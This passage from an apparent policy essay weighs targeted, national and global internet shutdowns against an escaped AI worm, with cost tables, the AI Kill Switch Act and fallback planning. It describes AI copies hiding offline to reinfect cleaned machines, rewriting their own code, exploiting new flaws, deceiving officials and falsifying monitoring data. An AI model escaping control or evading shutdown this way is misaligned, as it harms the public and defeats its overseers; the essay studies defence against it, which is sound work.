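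A disconnected copy might also learn less about new weaknesses. The worm broke into three machines using flaws published after its model's training had ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. It relied on public security advice that it received while running. Without a connection, a copy could not obtain newly published advice, although it would keep what it already had.

Defenders would lose many of the same things, because they download patches, receive warnings and monitor machines over the internet, and many of their own AI tools run in distant data centres. Participants in all four RAND exercises raised the need for AI-based defences, which a broad shutdown could disable. During the WannaCry attack, NHS trusts that shut down their email similarly cut off one of their own channels of communication.

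A capable AI might also expect to be disconnected and plan for it. Advance notice helps hospitals and businesses get ready, but it could also give the AI time to prepare. Copies might wait on disconnected machines until the connection returned. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies could reinfect machines that defenders had already cleaned.

These disadvantages are much smaller for a narrow cut. A company that isolates an infected network can still use clean computers elsewhere to download patches and consult experts, whereas in a global shutdown nobody would have a working network.

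Infected machines must not be able to reconnect themselves. In the worm experiments, the AI changed its own code several times, so the researchers placed the isolation safeguards outside the virtual machines it could control. For the same reason, defenders should disconnect an infected computer using separate network equipment they trust rather than rely on the computer's own firewall.

### Comparing the benefit with the cost

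The break-even rule compares the expected loss averted with the cost of being offline. The table applies it to three cuts of five days each. It assumes that a targeted cut disconnects 100 companies and costs each of them $1 million a day. It also assumes that a national cut affects an economy producing $10 billion a day, that a global cut affects the world economy, which produces roughly $300 billion a day, and that each economy loses a fifth of its output while offline.

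| | Infected companies | One large country | Whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per day | $0.1 billion | $2 billion | $60 billion |
| Cost of five days | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | $300 billion |
| Loss that justifies a 10% chance of success | $5 billion | $100 billion | $3 trillion |

NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Against an AI worm that destructive, the targeted cut would be worthwhile even with a 10% chance of success, while the global cut would not be, even if it were certain to work. Estimates of outage costs vary more than tenfold, so the assumed costs could be much too high, but a tenth of the global cost would still be $30 billion. The national cut would cost as much as NotPetya's worldwide damage, and one country would normally bear only part of that damage.

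The two larger cuts must also add enough benefit over the targeted one to be worth their extra cost. A national cut is more likely to do so if defenders cannot tell which networks are infected.

The comparison changes if the AI threatens a catastrophe. A global cut with a 1% chance of success would break even if success prevented a loss of $30 trillion, about 100 days of world output. The AI that Vermeer considers could do far more damage, so even a shutdown that would probably fail might seem worthwhile.

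But a shutdown could also cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Suppose it would save humanity in 3% of cases, but in 4% it would disable defences that would otherwise have succeeded. It would then lower humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, and the greater the potential loss, the stronger the case against it. Vermeer raises the same problem for the electromagnetic pulse, which would make sense only if it harmed the AI's plans more than people's ability to respond. Nobody has reliable estimates of these chances for a global internet shutdown.

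The table also leaves out deaths. A national shutdown could delay ambulances and medical treatment, while an AI that controlled hospital or water systems could kill people if it stayed connected. Officials would have to weigh these risks as well as the financial cost, with little evidence about either.

### Who would decide, and what if they were wrong?

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order the shutdown of an AI company's system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The power would cover incidents in which an AI escaped control, interfered with a lawful shutdown, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, and disobeying it could cost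 up to $20 million a day.

The bill would settle who can give orders to a large AI company, but it would not create a power to disconnect the internet. It covers only businesses that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that were very expensive to develop. A company could not control copies of its AI on stolen computers, so ordering it to stop them would not work.

An official who can disconnect a network might still hesitate to do so. The essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* suggests that people might not even try, citing what happened when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Firing a chief executive is a poor model for a technical emergency, and OpenAI did pause training after the Hugging Face incident, though by then its models had already broken into another company. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable AI could deceive the people who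 would order a shutdown, or falsify the monitoring data they rely on.

Acting too readily is also expensive. If one alarm in twenty is real, officials who act on every alarm will disconnect twenty times for each actual outbreak. At the costs in the table, that comes to $10 billion per outbreak for targeted cuts and $200 billion for national ones. An attacker who could fake signs of an AI outbreak might also trick a country into disconnecting itself.

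Officials should therefore need more proof for larger cuts. Pausing one test disrupts little, so OpenAI's rule of stopping a test unless staff can rule out danger is sensible. Isolating a company's network requires somewhat better evidence, but waiting for certainty could let the AI spread. Before disconnecting a country, officials should have independent evidence from several networks that the outbreak is real and that narrower measures are failing.

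### Making a short cut affordable

Preparation can lower the cost of disconnecting. If backup systems reduced the output lost in the national example from 20% to 2%, five days offline would cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion. With a 10% chance of success, disconnecting would then be worthwhile if the expected loss from the outbreak were at least $10 billion, rather than $100 billion.

Participants in the RAND exercises wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. They also wanted communications that would still work if the AI had compromised ordinary networks, and a channel to the Chinese government set up before any crisis. Companies could prepare on a smaller scale by keeping patches and contact details offline and rehearsing how to work without the internet.

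Organisations that depend on AI also need something to use when its developer shuts it down. *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that they switch temporarily to weaker but safer models. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would consider requiring companies to be able to move users to a backup system or an earlier version. A fallback helps only if it is safe and runs on machines that the dangerous model does not control.

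Building shutdown switches into more systems creates new risks. Some RAND participants raised concerns about security and civil rights, since an intruder could trigger such a switch and a government could use it against its critics. A physical switch for one hospital network or data centre is less dangerous than a central one for a whole country, because misuse would affect fewer people.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the second group, he recommends investing immediately in making systems more resilient, so that an AI has fewer to attack. Much of that investment would be useful even if no such AI ever appeared. For example, a hospital that can work offline for five days can also cope with a failed software update or an ordinary worm.
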